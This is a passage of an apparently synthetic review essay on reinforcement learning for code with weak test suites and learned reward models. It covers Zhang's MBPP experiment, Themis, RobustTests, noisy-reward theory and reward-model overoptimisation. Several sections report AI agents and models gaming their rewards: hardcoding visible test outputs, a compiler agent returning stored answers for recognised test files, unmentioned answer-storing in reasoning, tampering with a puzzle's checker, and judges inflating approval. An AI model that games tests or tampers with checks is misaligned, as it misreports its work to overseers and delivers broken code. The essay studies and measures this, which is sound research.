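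EvalPlus did something similar for HumanEval and MBPP, and its extra tests lower almost every model's score. *Themis*, by Ye, Liu and colleagues, reports scores with and without the extra tests for four 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. Before any further training, the extra tests lowered the models' HumanEval scores by 4 to 9 points and their MBPP scores by 11 to 14. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, for example, fell from 83.5% to 71.7% on MBPP, so about one in seven of its programs that passed the original tests failed at least one extra test.

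A developer who tests locally with the original MBPP suite and then runs MBPP+ should expect a drop of roughly this size, whether or not fine-tuning worked. If the drop is the same before and after training, it doesn't affect the measured gain. The drop grew slightly in one of Ye and colleagues' runs, where training on contest problems took Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct from 83.5% to 83.9% on the original tests and from 71.7% to 70.7% on MBPP+. The one-point decline on MBPP+ is only about four tasks, so this may well be chance.

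### The same training with two sets of tests

These figures describe test suites, but they don't show what happens to a model that trains on a weak one. Zhang's July 2026 experiment investigated that question.

Zhang ran the 400-step training on 250 MBPP tasks in two versions, one with rewards from the original tests and the other with rewards from the much larger set of extra tests in MBPP+. All other settings were identical, so a consistent difference between the versions must come from the tests. Zhang ran five random seeds of each version with Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, then repeated the design with deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Zhang preregistered the main comparisons, fixing the questions and the criteria for answering them before seeing the data.

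The Qwen models earned 8.37 points more training reward from the original tests than from the extra ones. But on the held-out tasks from MBPP and HumanEval+, the models trained on the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference. Zhang had decided in advance to accept a loss of less than 1.5 points, so the weak original tests met the threshold.

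That result offers limited reassurance, because both versions of the training improved the Qwen models by only about two points on the held-out tasks. The experiment can't rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be around a third of that gain.

The study gives several figures for how common false positives were, and they differ mainly in what they are a share of. Zhang counted a program if it passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. I.e. these are apparent false positives, some of which turned out to be correct. For the Qwen models:

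| Apparent false positives as a share of | Share |
|---|---|
| All attempts in training (2,821 of about 32,000) | 8.8% |
| Attempts that earned a reward (2,821 of about 18,800) | 15% |
| Rewarded attempts on the 77 tasks that an audit had flagged | 45.9% |
| Rewarded attempts on the other 173 tasks | 2.1% |

Zhang describes the 8.8% in one place as a share of rewarded attempts, but the counts match only a share of all attempts. The counts also account for the extra reward. The models passed both sets of tests in 50.0% of attempts and only the original tests in another 8.8%, for an average reward of 58.8%. The models trained on the extra tests averaged 50.4%, which gives the 8.37-point difference.

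The 15% matters most for transfer because it hardly changed during training, averaging 14.5% in the first quarter of the run and 15.2% in the last. If 15% of passing programs are false positives throughout, a ten-point rise in reward still contains about 8.5 points of real improvement on the training tasks. The weak tests therefore made the reward much too high but exaggerated its growth only slightly, so they would cause a large gap between the reward and an official score, but only a small gap between the gains in each.

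### Checking the apparent false positives

An extra test can be faulty, so failing one doesn't prove a program is wrong. Zhang classified all 2,821 apparent false positives from the Qwen runs using written rules and confirmed 1,342 of them, or 48%, as wrong. These confirmed wrong programs made up about 4% of all attempts and 7% of rewarded ones. Most of the others failed because an extra test rejected correct code, used an input the task excludes, or required a convention the task doesn't specify. Some were correct but ran too slowly on large inputs.

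A balanced-brackets task in MBPP produced 81 apparent false positives in the Qwen runs. Of these, 60 failed a single extra test, on whether an empty string is balanced. The task doesn't specify this, so Zhang didn't count those programs as wrong. The other 21 failures were stronger evidence of wrong programs.

The 48% depends on judgements like this one. It was 69% under the first version of the rules and fell as Zhang found more failures to excuse. It also depends on which tasks were sampled, because wrong programs cluster on a few of them. The 95% interval runs from 36% to 61%. The deepseek-coder runs gave 45% and the Llama runs 63%, though Zhang checked the Llama programs least thoroughly. The evidence probably doesn't support an estimate more precise than "about half".

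Stronger models can spot many of these errors by reading the code. Zhang gave two of them a mixture of confirmed wrong programs and correct ones from the deepseek-coder and Llama runs, without letting them run any code. GPT-5.6 ranked a random correct program above a random wrong one about 96% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so about 89% of the time. GPT-5.6 had earlier reviewed part of the project's files, which may have helped it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate fell to 62% on programs it had written itself. Those were different programs, so the drop doesn't show that models judge their own work more leniently, but it does suggest that a strong model is more useful as an extra check when training a small model than when training itself.

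### Predicting which tasks have weak tests

Zhang also tried to predict which tasks would produce false positives. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the model and ran both sets of tests on them. A task's leakiness is the share of programs passing the original tests that fail at least one extra test. If 10 of the 16 pass the original tests and 4 of those 10 fail an extra test, the leakiness is 0.4.

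Across 216 tasks, leakiness before training had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that were apparent false positives during training. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures put the tasks in the same order.) After adjusting for task difficulty, the correlation was 0.79. It was 0.81 for deepseek-coder and 0.70 for Llama. A high correlation is unsurprising, since both measurements use the same tests and 400 training steps changed the model only modestly. But it makes the audit useful, because the audit needs only one round of sampling and no training.

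The audit can miss a weak test suite if the model rarely passes it. One task had a leakiness of zero because only one of 16 samples passed and that sample was correct, but most of the programs rewarded on that task during training appeared to be false positives. Training attempts later revealed weak tests on 74 tasks that had passed the audit.

False positives were also concentrated, with the worst 18 of the 250 tasks accounting for about half of them. A developer could therefore remove much of the problem by repairing a few test suites. On some of those tasks, though, the extra tests were at fault, so the developer would have to check both sets.

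### When every passing program is wrong

In GRPO, the effect of a false positive on training depends on the other attempts in its group. If two of eight attempts pass, one a correct program and the other the bracket counter, both get the same advantage, so the update reinforces them equally.

Now suppose both passing programs are bracket counters. The update then reinforces only the wrong method. It also makes the six failures less probable, including any that used the right method but had a small coding error. Training on this group therefore moves the model away from the correct solution.

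Such groups are most common on tasks that the model can rarely solve. If it writes a correct program with probability q and a wrong program that passes with probability w, a group of eight has at least one passing program but no correct one with probability

(1 − q)⁸ − (1 − q − w)⁸

With w at 15%, this is about 5% when q is 30%, but 50% when q is 5%. False positives should therefore do the most damage on hard tasks with thin tests.

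Zhang found that in 11.9% of the Qwen groups with any passing program, every passing program was an apparent false positive. The figures for deepseek-coder and Llama were 13.7% and 13.9%. The share of groups whose passing programs were all confirmed wrong must be lower. On tasks where every passing program in the audit had been an apparent false positive, 14.9% of the groups with mixed rewards contained a program that passed both sets of tests, compared with 98.8% on tasks with no measured leakiness.

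Wrong programs didn't take over despite the many misdirected updates. Zhang's explanation is that training selected errors the models already made and added no new ones. To test this, Zhang examined samples from the untrained models on 11 tasks with a recurrent wrong output, looking only at those that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. On 9 of the 11 tasks (7 if the samples from the three families are pooled), the wrong output was at least as common in these samples as among the trained models' false positives. The models also hadn't settled on particular wrong programs. On the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different.

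Zhang then trained the deepseek-coder and Llama models for 800 steps, with three new seeds per version, in case 400 had been too few. The share of groups with only false positives didn't grow in either family. The deepseek-coder result is fairly convincing, but the Llama runs were probably too noisy to reveal a rise of four points.

This account fits the evidence for the small models, short exercises and short training that Zhang studied. The models also improved so little that any harmful habit had little chance to develop. There was a hint of local damage on the 47 held-out MBPP tasks with weak tests, where the Qwen models trained on the original tests ended 1.6 points behind. On the other 81 tasks there was practically no difference. But Zhang chose this comparison after seeing the data, and in the deepseek-coder runs the difference went the other way.

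The official EvalPlus rule requires a program to pass both the original and the extra tests, but the extra-test reward and the held-out scores left out the original tests. For most MBPP tasks the two sets share no tests, so a program can pass all the extra tests and fail an original one. This happened in 1.25% of the rewarded attempts in the main extra-test runs. When Zhang applied the official rule to the deepseek-coder and Llama results, scores fell by 0.2 to 0.9 points, and the gap between the two versions of training changed by at most about 0.1 points. Zhang hadn't kept the programs needed to rescore the Qwen models.

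### Experiments in which better tests helped

Other researchers replaced weak tests and got better models. Ye and colleagues' framework, Themis, writes tests for contest problems automatically. A language model reads the problem and writes two programs, one that generates inputs and one that checks whether an input obeys the problem's limits. A known correct solution then supplies the expected outputs. To limit the computation needed for training, Themis selects about 20 tests per problem that catch as many sample wrong programs as possible.

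Ye and colleagues applied this to TACO, a collection of contest problems, about 40% of which had five tests or fewer. They trained four models with GRPO, once with TACO's own tests and once with the new ones. The table gives each model's average score across LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

| Model | Before training | TACO's own tests | Themis tests | Themis minus TACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
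| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1 | 52.7 | 53.9 | +1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.9 | 55.3 | 57.1 | +1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 42.6 | 54.9 | 55.7 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 57.2 | 57.9 | 59.4 | +1.5 |

(Ye and colleagues print 56.7 for the first model with Themis tests, but its three scores average 53.9.) The paper's headline improvement of 3% to 5% compares the trained models with untrained ones. The last column shows the effect of the tests, which is at most 1.8 points. Scores were higher with the new tests in all four comparisons, but the differences seem to come from single training runs, and some problems were left out because Themis couldn't write tests for them. This makes the comparison less clean than Zhang's.

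The same paper shows that weak tests can also stall training. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 10,000 problems from KodCode, a synthetic dataset, and the reward quickly rose to nearly 1. Few groups of programs then had mixed results to learn from, so training almost stopped. The model's average score went from 57.2 to 56.7. Removing the easiest problems and those with very few tests brought it to 57.7, and adding Themis tests to the remaining problems brought it to 58.8. The original tests probably hurt mainly because they no longer distinguished between programs, and less because they pushed the model towards particular wrong ones.

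Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and about 3,300 contest problems of moderate difficulty. In their method, RobustTests, a language model writes programs that pass some of the existing tests and fail others, then writes new tests meant to make those programs fail. The researchers discard invalid tests and group the rest by which faulty programs they catch, so that the final suite covers many kinds of error.

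Training with the problems' existing tests gave a score of 65.4% on LiveCodeBench, and training with the new tests gave 67.8%. Both runs used the same kind of reward and about 40 tests per problem. Adding a little partial credit for programs that pass some of the tests raised the score to 68.4%, so most of the three-point gain came from the new tests. However, the paper reports no repeated runs, and on the 279 LiveCodeBench problems that Yue and colleagues used, 2.4 points would be about seven problems.

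More tests weren't enough by themselves. Two other ways of generating tests, including asking a language model for them, gave 65.3% and 65.8%, about the same as the existing suite. Manual inspection also showed that about 10% of the new tests that passed the filter were still invalid and could reject a correct program. Without the filter, the score with the all-or-nothing reward dropped from 67.8% to 66.0%, which would cancel most of the benefit.

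Even the best generated test suites miss many errors. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) collected wrong submissions to programming contests and selected 9,347 that failed in different ways. Tests from the best combination of model and method it tried caught only about 60% of them. Ye and colleagues report about 95% for Themis, but language models wrote their wrong programs, using the same procedure that produced the programs used to choose the tests. Luo and colleagues had also removed near-duplicates and the most obvious failures. Their 60% is therefore probably a better guide than the Themis figure to how well a suite catches rare errors, but a worse guide to the share of all wrong programs it misses.

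### Random errors and repeatable ones

Other researchers have studied mistaken rewards by adding errors on purpose. Their results depend mostly on whether the model can learn to trigger the error. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format. A model can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one.

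Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested random errors by training Qwen3-8B on MBPP. In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed every test result for a whole group of attempts, so that passes became failures and failures became passes. If this happens with probability p, the advantages keep their normal sign with probability 1 − p and flip with probability p. The average push on the model is then

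(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

times its normal size. At 20% noise, the model still gets 60% of the push in the right direction, and at 50% it gets none.

The results roughly follow this pattern. Without noise, the models reached an average reward of 0.890 on 90 validation tasks. They stayed within one point of that with up to 20% noise, lost about two points at 30%, and lost substantially more at 40% and above. The one-point differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

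Errors in single attempts seemed to hurt training more than errors across whole groups. With 10% noise, the best validation reward averaged 0.864 when the errors reversed all results for single attempts, compared with 0.891 for whole groups. This makes sense because errors in single attempts distort GRPO's comparison within the group. Only two runs had errors in single attempts, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

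We can't infer much about the bracket counter from these experiments. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time the model returned to a task, whereas the errors from thin tests are the same every time. Their noise-free reward also came from MBPP's three original tests, which Zhang found to be leaky, so they were adding random errors to a reward that already contained persistent ones.

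*Rate or Fate?* (2026) presents a theory of noisy rewards based on the true-positive rate, which is the chance that a correct answer is rewarded, and the false-positive rate, which is the chance that a wrong one is. J is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. The theory predicts that wrong answers disappear during training if J is positive, with noise mainly slowing learning, and that they replace correct ones if J is negative. J is far above zero for a test suite like MBPP's, because the suite accepts nearly all correct programs and rejects most wrong ones.

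Zhang's results agree with part of this. Wrong programs didn't take over, but in the Qwen and Llama runs they didn't clearly disappear either, possibly because J is an average over all wrong answers. A particular bracket counter that passes every test gets the reward as reliably as a correct program does. The difference between the two rates is then zero for that program, so the reward doesn't train the model to avoid it.

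Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, showed how much harm systematic errors in a checker can do. They trained small models on decimal arithmetic, and training with an exact checker raised accuracy from about 20% to 90%. They then altered the checker so that it also accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and otherwise did mostly correct arithmetic, so accuracy rose, but not as high as with the exact checker. When the word was "python", the models began writing Python-like code followed by made-up output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

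The overall error rate at the start didn't predict which of these would happen. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one, and training levelled off early. Accepting only those on one side of the right answer meant the checker made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, probably because it taught the models to aim too high or too low. For the trigger words, the outcome depended on how often the model already used the rewarded pattern and whether answers with that pattern tended to be better or worse than its other answers. Patterns that went with bad answers led to collapse if they were common and usually faded if they were rare.

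Systematic false negatives were much less harmful. When the checker rejected correct answers in one format, the models learned to avoid that format, and training later caught up.

### Why the results differ

Zhang found almost no benefit from better tests, while Ye and colleagues and the RobustTests experiment found gains of 0.8 to 2.4 points. These results are closer than they look, since Zhang's upper bound is 0.75 points and single training runs can easily differ by a point by chance. Chance probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because all four of Ye and colleagues' models did better with the new tests.

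The studies also differ in whether a model could exploit the same error across problems. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the same word earned a reward on every problem, so the models had one simple thing to learn. Zhang's false positives were tied to particular tasks. Counting brackets, for example, earns a reward on one exercise but doesn't help with others. A model could memorise hundreds of such errors, but it couldn't combine them into a single strategy, and 400 steps gives it little time even to memorise them.

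Contest problems may fall somewhere in between. A brute-force program can pass thin tests on many problems but fail an official suite with large inputs and a time limit. A program that ignores unusual inputs can also pass thin tests and fail the official suite. A model could learn either approach as a general habit and lose points on new problems too. This could have happened in the Themis and RobustTests runs, since both used contest problems, but nobody has shown that it did.

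Besides removing false positives, harder tests can help by lowering rewards that are too close to 1, which gives GRPO more groups to learn from, as in the KodCode runs. Zhang's tasks had less room for this because the models passed the original tests only 59% of the time.

I think weak tests mostly inflate the reward when the tasks are short and their errors have little in common. They start to reduce the model's real ability when it can learn one shortcut that works across many tasks. This is a guess, because the experiments it is based on differ in model size, data and benchmark all at once. A better test would be to repeat Zhang's design, with its fixed tasks and multiple seeds, on contest problems and a model of at least 7 billion parameters.

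## Optimising against visible tests and learned reward models

In Zhang's experiment, the reward and the real success rate rose roughly together. They diverge when a developer selects more strongly for reward, because selection favours every program with a high score, including those scored highly by mistake. This happens even without training.

### Choosing the best of n attempts

Suppose a model attempts equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. On easy tasks, 50% of its programs are correct, 5% are wrong but pass the visible tests, and the rest fail those tests. On hard tasks, 2% are correct and 8% are wrong but pass. The harness samples up to n programs per task and submits the first one that passes the visible tests.

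| Attempts allowed (n) | Tasks with a passing program | Tasks with a correct submission | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.5% | 26.0% | 6.5 |
| 4 | 65.1% | 47.0% | 18.1 |
| 16 | 90.7% | 53.6% | 37.1 |
| 64 | 99.9% | 55.4% | 44.5 |

The tests and the model are the same in every row. Going from 4 attempts to 16 raises the visible score by 26 points but the true score by only 7. Nearly all the easy tasks have passed by the fourth attempt, so almost all the new passes come from hard tasks, where four out of five passing programs are wrong. More attempts cannot raise the true score above 55.5%.

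Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this ceiling in real models. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests to pick a program and the much larger EvalPlus suites to check it. Programs that passed the original tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models, and in many cases a weak model with unlimited attempts couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o. When the scoring gave a point for each correct program and deducted points for each wrong one, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer.

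Rejection sampling builds training sets by the same procedure. A developer who draws more attempts in order to cover the hard tasks also collects a larger share of wrong solutions to train on. (Keeping whichever saved version of a model has the best local score is selection of this kind too.)

### When the true score falls

In the example, the true score levels off but never drops. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that the true score can drop when a model is optimised against a learned reward model. Human ratings of every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised a language model against these using best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. The scores from the smaller models kept rising,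 while the score from the large model rose and then fell.

Two formulas fitted the true score R well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the answers have moved from the original model's. α is the early benefit of optimisation, and β is how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that benefit. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Since d grows slowly with n, from about 1.1 at 8 attempts to 2.4 at 1,000, a developer who picks the best of 8 stays close to the start of the curve.

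Ordinary noise explains part of this. If the measured score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, then on average only a fraction of an answer's lead over the average is real:

real fraction = variance of true score / (variance of true score + variance of noise)

If true scores and measurement errors have equal variances, an answer that measures ten points above average has a true score five points above average, on average. But in this account a higher measured score always goes with a higher expected true score, so noise alone can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues concluded that something else must also contribute. A plausible cause is that a reward model makes larger errors on unusual answers, which strong optimisation finds.

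Larger reward models and more preference data both gave better true scores. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its true score peaked at about the same distance. These results concerned general written instructions. In programming, researchers can estimate the true score with hidden tests and read the programs that fail them. Later work has done this to find out why the proxy and true scores differ.

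### Incomplete programs, fitted programs and tampering

Three behaviours can make a visible score too high. An incomplete program is written to solve the whole task but misses a case, as the bracket counter does. A fitted program has no general method and instead targets the visible cases, for example by storing their answers. In tampering, an agent changes the tests or something else the score depends on, so passing no longer gives any information about the program.

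An incomplete program that passes the local tests may also pass the official tests if they too cover few cases. A program fitted to the local tests usually fails the official ones, because they use other inputs. Tampering with local files does not raise the score in an official run that uses its own clean copy of the tests.

In *X-Coder* (2026), fitting to the visible tests hardly affected the official score. Researchers read 700 programs that the paper's model, trained by reinforcement learning, had written for LiveCodeBench problems. Sixty of them (8.6%) showed a hacking pattern, and 56 of those stored the sample inputs and outputs. Of the sixty, 59 failed all the hidden tests, and the one that passed also contained a correct general algorithm. Only 134 of the 700 programs failed, so the pattern appeared in 44% of the failures. The model seems to have done this mostly when it couldn't solve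 the problem.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) checked in *EvilGenie* how well hidden tests detect fitting to visible tests. They gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, in a workspace where the agents could read and edit the visible tests. They held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents.

Across the three agents, 14 submissions passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. People who read the code judged seven of these to be reward hacking. Three more used a shortcut that worked on many inputs without solving the problem, which Gabor and colleagues call a heuristic and count separately. The other four were honest attempts, three of them too slow and one missing an edge case. The detector missed three heuristic solutions from Claude Code that passed all the tests, including the held-out ones. It also missed programs in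 which agents stored a few answers but still failed the visible tests, because it compares only programs that pass those tests.

Language models that read the code did better. On problems with clear specifications, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no case that the reviewers knew of. However, the comparison included only a dozen confirmed cases of hacking, and people mostly read submissions that a detector had already flagged. Short contest programs are also easier to judge than large projects.

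Hardcoding was far more common when the tests were faulty. Nine problems had tests that broke the problem's own rules or accepted only one of several valid outputs. The agents hardcoded answers in 9 of 27 attempts on those problems, compared with 4 of 435 on the others. A correct solution often can't pass a faulty test, so a developer who leaves such tests in a training set mostly rewards code fitted to the tests.

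### SpecBench and larger programs

Visible tests leave little of a ten-line function unchecked, but they can miss much more of a large program. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has 30 tasks, ranging from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and a visible suite, averaging 59 tests, that mostly checks one feature at a time. A held-out suite, averaging 93 tests, checks features in combination. For an SQL database, a visible test might check joining two tables or grouping rows, while a held-out test might do both and then filter the groups. Each task has a reference program that passes both suites.

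Zhao and colleagues studied agents working against tests, without updating any model's weights. The agents wrote code, ran the visible tests and revised the code, and a search program decided which version to continue from. The held-out tests belong to the same task the agent worked on, which is the weakest of the three senses of "held-out". The results therefore show how selection by visible tests affects a program, and only suggest how it might affect a model in training.

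Nearly all the agents scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code, for example, scored 43 to 48 points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones, depending on the search method. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though none had a gap of zero.

The gap also grew with program size. Its 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the reference program's length. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000. However, length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the number of ways features can interact grows much faster than the number of tests for single features.

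Most of the gap between visible and held-out scores came from programs whose parts didn't work together. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code for grouping couldn't find columns that the code for joining had added. Deliberate exploits were rare, but on the C compiler task an agent wrote a program that recognised the visible test files and returned stored output for them. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search program discarded it in favour of the exploit, which had a higher visible score.

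Adding tests, the obvious remedy, had mixed results when Zhao and colleagues compared three levels of coverage using the same held-out suite. The basic level had only single-feature tests, the next added tests that combine features, and full coverage added combinations about as hard as the held-out ones. Adding combinations cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, but richer tests widened it by 25 points on the C compiler. The gap hardly changed on several other tasks.

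Zhao and colleagues argue that richer tests help an agent that could do the work but had no signal to do it, and can backfire on a harder task with conflicting demands that the agent can't meet. This explanation is plausible, but both of the striking results are shaky. The SQL task has only 11 held-out tests, so each one changes the score by about nine points. On the C compiler task, the gap in separate runs of one search method ranged from 0 to 99 points, so a few runs with stored answers could change the average substantially. A gap of zero isn't necessarily good either, since a compiler that fails every test also has a gap of zero.

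Calling the whole gap reward hacking, as the paper does, is also too strong. Zhao and colleagues ran their C compiler tests on a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision with a different test suite. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. It handled nearly all valid programs correctly, and almost all the failures came from invalid programs that it should have refused to compile. The suite used to build it had never checked for that, so the gap looks like missing functionality rather than gaming.

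More search didn't reliably close the gap between visible and hidden scores. In an earlier version of the work, agents tried to speed up 43 pieces of GPU code. The visible score was the speed of the piece alone, and the hidden score was the training speed of a full model that used it. The share of tasks that improved on the visible score exceeded the share that improved on the hidden score by 26 percentage points after 10 steps and by 58 after 100. Some of this gap may also arise without agents exploiting the visible score, because speeding up a piece that takes little of the total running time can have no noticeable effect on the full model's speed.

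### Reward models in place of tests

Good tests are hard to produce, so developers want to train on problems that have none. A learned reward model makes this possible, but it risks the rise and subsequent fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues found. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model for programs that avoided a visible collapse.

They first trained Qwen3-8B-Base with ordinary test rewards on 24,000 contest problems and kept the programs it wrote along the way. They then paired programs that passed every test with programs that failed at least one, and trained the reward model to score the passing program higher. In the standard formula for such training, the probability that program A is better than program B is

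1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

They added pairs in which the worse program was a solution to a different problem, so that the model's output would depend on the problem as well as the code.

Zhu and colleagues then used these scores as the reward for a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B-Base. They compared this with test rewards and with two existing reward models, SkyworkRM (general-purpose) and AceCodeRM (for code). The larger training set adds 20,000 synthetic problems without tests.

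| Reward | Training problems | LiveCodeBench | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 13.75 | 24.96 |
| Tests | 24,000 | 23.60 | 37.01 |
| CodeScaler | 24,000 | 24.80 | 38.56 |
| CodeScaler | 44,000 | 25.76 | 39.60 |
| AceCodeRM | 24,000 | 22.75 | 33.19 |
| AceCodeRM | 44,000 | 18.81 | 32.43 |
| SkyworkRM | 24,000 | 18.50 | 29.33 |
| SkyworkRM | 44,000 | 17.69 | 30.98 |

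Training with ordinary tests alone produces most of the headline rise from 13.75 to 25.76. Part of the rise may also come from learning the output format, since the starting point is a base model. With the same 24,000 training problems, using CodeScaler instead of tests raises the LiveCodeBench score by 1.2 points, which could easily be chance. The evidence for CodeScaler is stronger on the larger Qwen3-14B-Base, which averages 43.35 with CodeScaler and 39.12 with tests.

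On the larger set, training with SkyworkRM collapsed, with replies growing extremely long and the reward falling sharply. The table gives the best checkpoint saved before the collapse. With AceCodeRM, the model got steadily worse as training went on.

Two safeguards probably helped CodeScaler. The harness gives a reward of zero to any reply that doesn't contain exactly one block of code that parses as valid Python. Without this rule, a reward model can give a high score to code that doesn't run. The harness also converts each raw score s to ln(1 + eˢ), so valid programs always get more than zero. Adding both safeguards to SkyworkRM raised its LiveCodeBench result from 18.50 to 20.74. Switching to CodeScaler's reward model raised the result to 24.80, so the better reward model mattered more than the safeguards.

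CodeScaler still depends on tests, because tests labelled the programs it was trained on. Zhu and colleagues built a second reward model from a run on KodCode, whose tests are synthetic. Models trained with it scored 11.58 on Codeforces contest problems, against 15.95 for models trained with the original. They also report that CodeScaler ranks a correct program above a wrong one 88% of the time. That figure comes from a run of the same model on the same problems that supplied CodeScaler's training pairs, so accuracy is probably lower on new problems. It may be lower still on programs from a model trained to score well with CodeScaler.

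A general language model can also act as a judge without special training. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, gives a simple formula for how far such a judge overstates accuracy:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted − accuracy × share of correct answers rejected

In one test, Qwen3-1.7B judged programs it had written for LiveCodeBench. About 30% were correct, and the judge accepted 44.5% of the wrong ones. Those wrongly accepted programs add about 31 points to the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true share correct, and rejected correct programs bring the gap down to 27.5. The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so it is at most 10 points for a model that solves 90% of its tasks and 70 points for one that solves 30%. This may partly explain why weaker models had larger gaps in SpecBench.

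Training then pushes the gap towards that limit. On school mathematics, Zhou trained a model on its own verdicts while preventing it from reasoning at length. The judge's approval rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The same procedure did not inflate approval when the reward was for exact answers. The effect also appeared in code without any training, when the judge only chose among several attempts. Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it had to grade cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to 1%.

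### Tests that a model writes

A unit test written by a model has some of the same independence, because the model works out the expected output from the problem statement without seeing the program. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the ReasonFlux-Coder models to write both programs and tests. They rewarded the models for writing tests that accept correct programs and reject wrong ones.

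They also worked out when such tests are good enough. Let p be the share of the tests that are correct, a the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and b the chance that it passes a wrong test. A correct program passes only the correct tests, so its lead over a wrong program is

μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b

If p is 0.8, a is 0.4 and b is 0.1, a correct program passes 80% of the tests, a wrong one passes 34%, and μ is 0.46. Whenever μ is positive, the correct program will almost certainly rank higher given enough tests. But μ is negative on, for example, a yes-or-no problem where only 40% of the tests are right, because a correct program passes 40% of them and a program that answers at random passes 50%.

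The proof assumes that the tests' errors are independent. In practice, a model that overlooks empty inputs will probably overlook them in every test it writes, so a hundred tests would be hardly better than ten.

Wang and colleagues used the 4-billion-parameter ReasonFlux-Coder to write the reward tests for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. After 150 steps, the gains were comparable to those from training with the problems' own tests. This agrees with the CodeScaler result and has the same qualification, because Wang and colleagues had trained the test writer using existing tests for about 4,500 problems. Both projects got more training out of a supply of good tests, but still needed that supply to begin with. A run of 150 steps may also be too short to reveal which errors the test writer misses.

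### Hidden scores over a training run

The most direct evidence comes from runs that track a hidden score alongside the reward. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a model trained to repair faulty code and rewarded only for passing tests it could see. Its pass rate on those tests quickly approached 100%, while its pass rate on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%. Over the same period, the model increasingly stored answers to the visible tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, its written reasoning almost never mentioned this, so a developer who read only the reasoning would have missed it.

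In other runs the gap didn't grow. The false-positive share stayed flat in Zhang's short runs on small models, for example. *ViCo* (2026) reports a longer run, on code that reproduces a chart from an image. Its reward compares structured descriptions of the charts, and researchers checked it against separate ratings by GPT-4o. The reward and the ratings rose together over 2,000 steps, twice the normal length, except that the ratings dipped from 3.6 to 3.5 after step 1,500.

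Length alone therefore doesn't determine the outcome. In the code-repair run, the model could see the tests, and storing the answers worked on every task. Zhang's models had no such shortcut, because there are few ways for a chart to earn a high reward without looking roughly right.

A model's earlier training matters too. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an arithmetic puzzle in which a model could earn the reward by solving the problem or by tampering with the environment's check. They recorded exactly which answers were correct but never trained on that record. Six of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning got better at the puzzle without learning to tamper.

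Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, o4-mini, before reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the check, as rejection sampling does, and about 1.2% of those had passed by tampering. That was enough to make several models tamper during reinforcement learning. The tampering rate rose from near zero to a peak of 80% to 90% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, while Llama-3.1-8B still hardly tampered. When they removed the tampered examples and repeated the run with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tampering stayed near zero and the model legitimately solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any remedy they tried.

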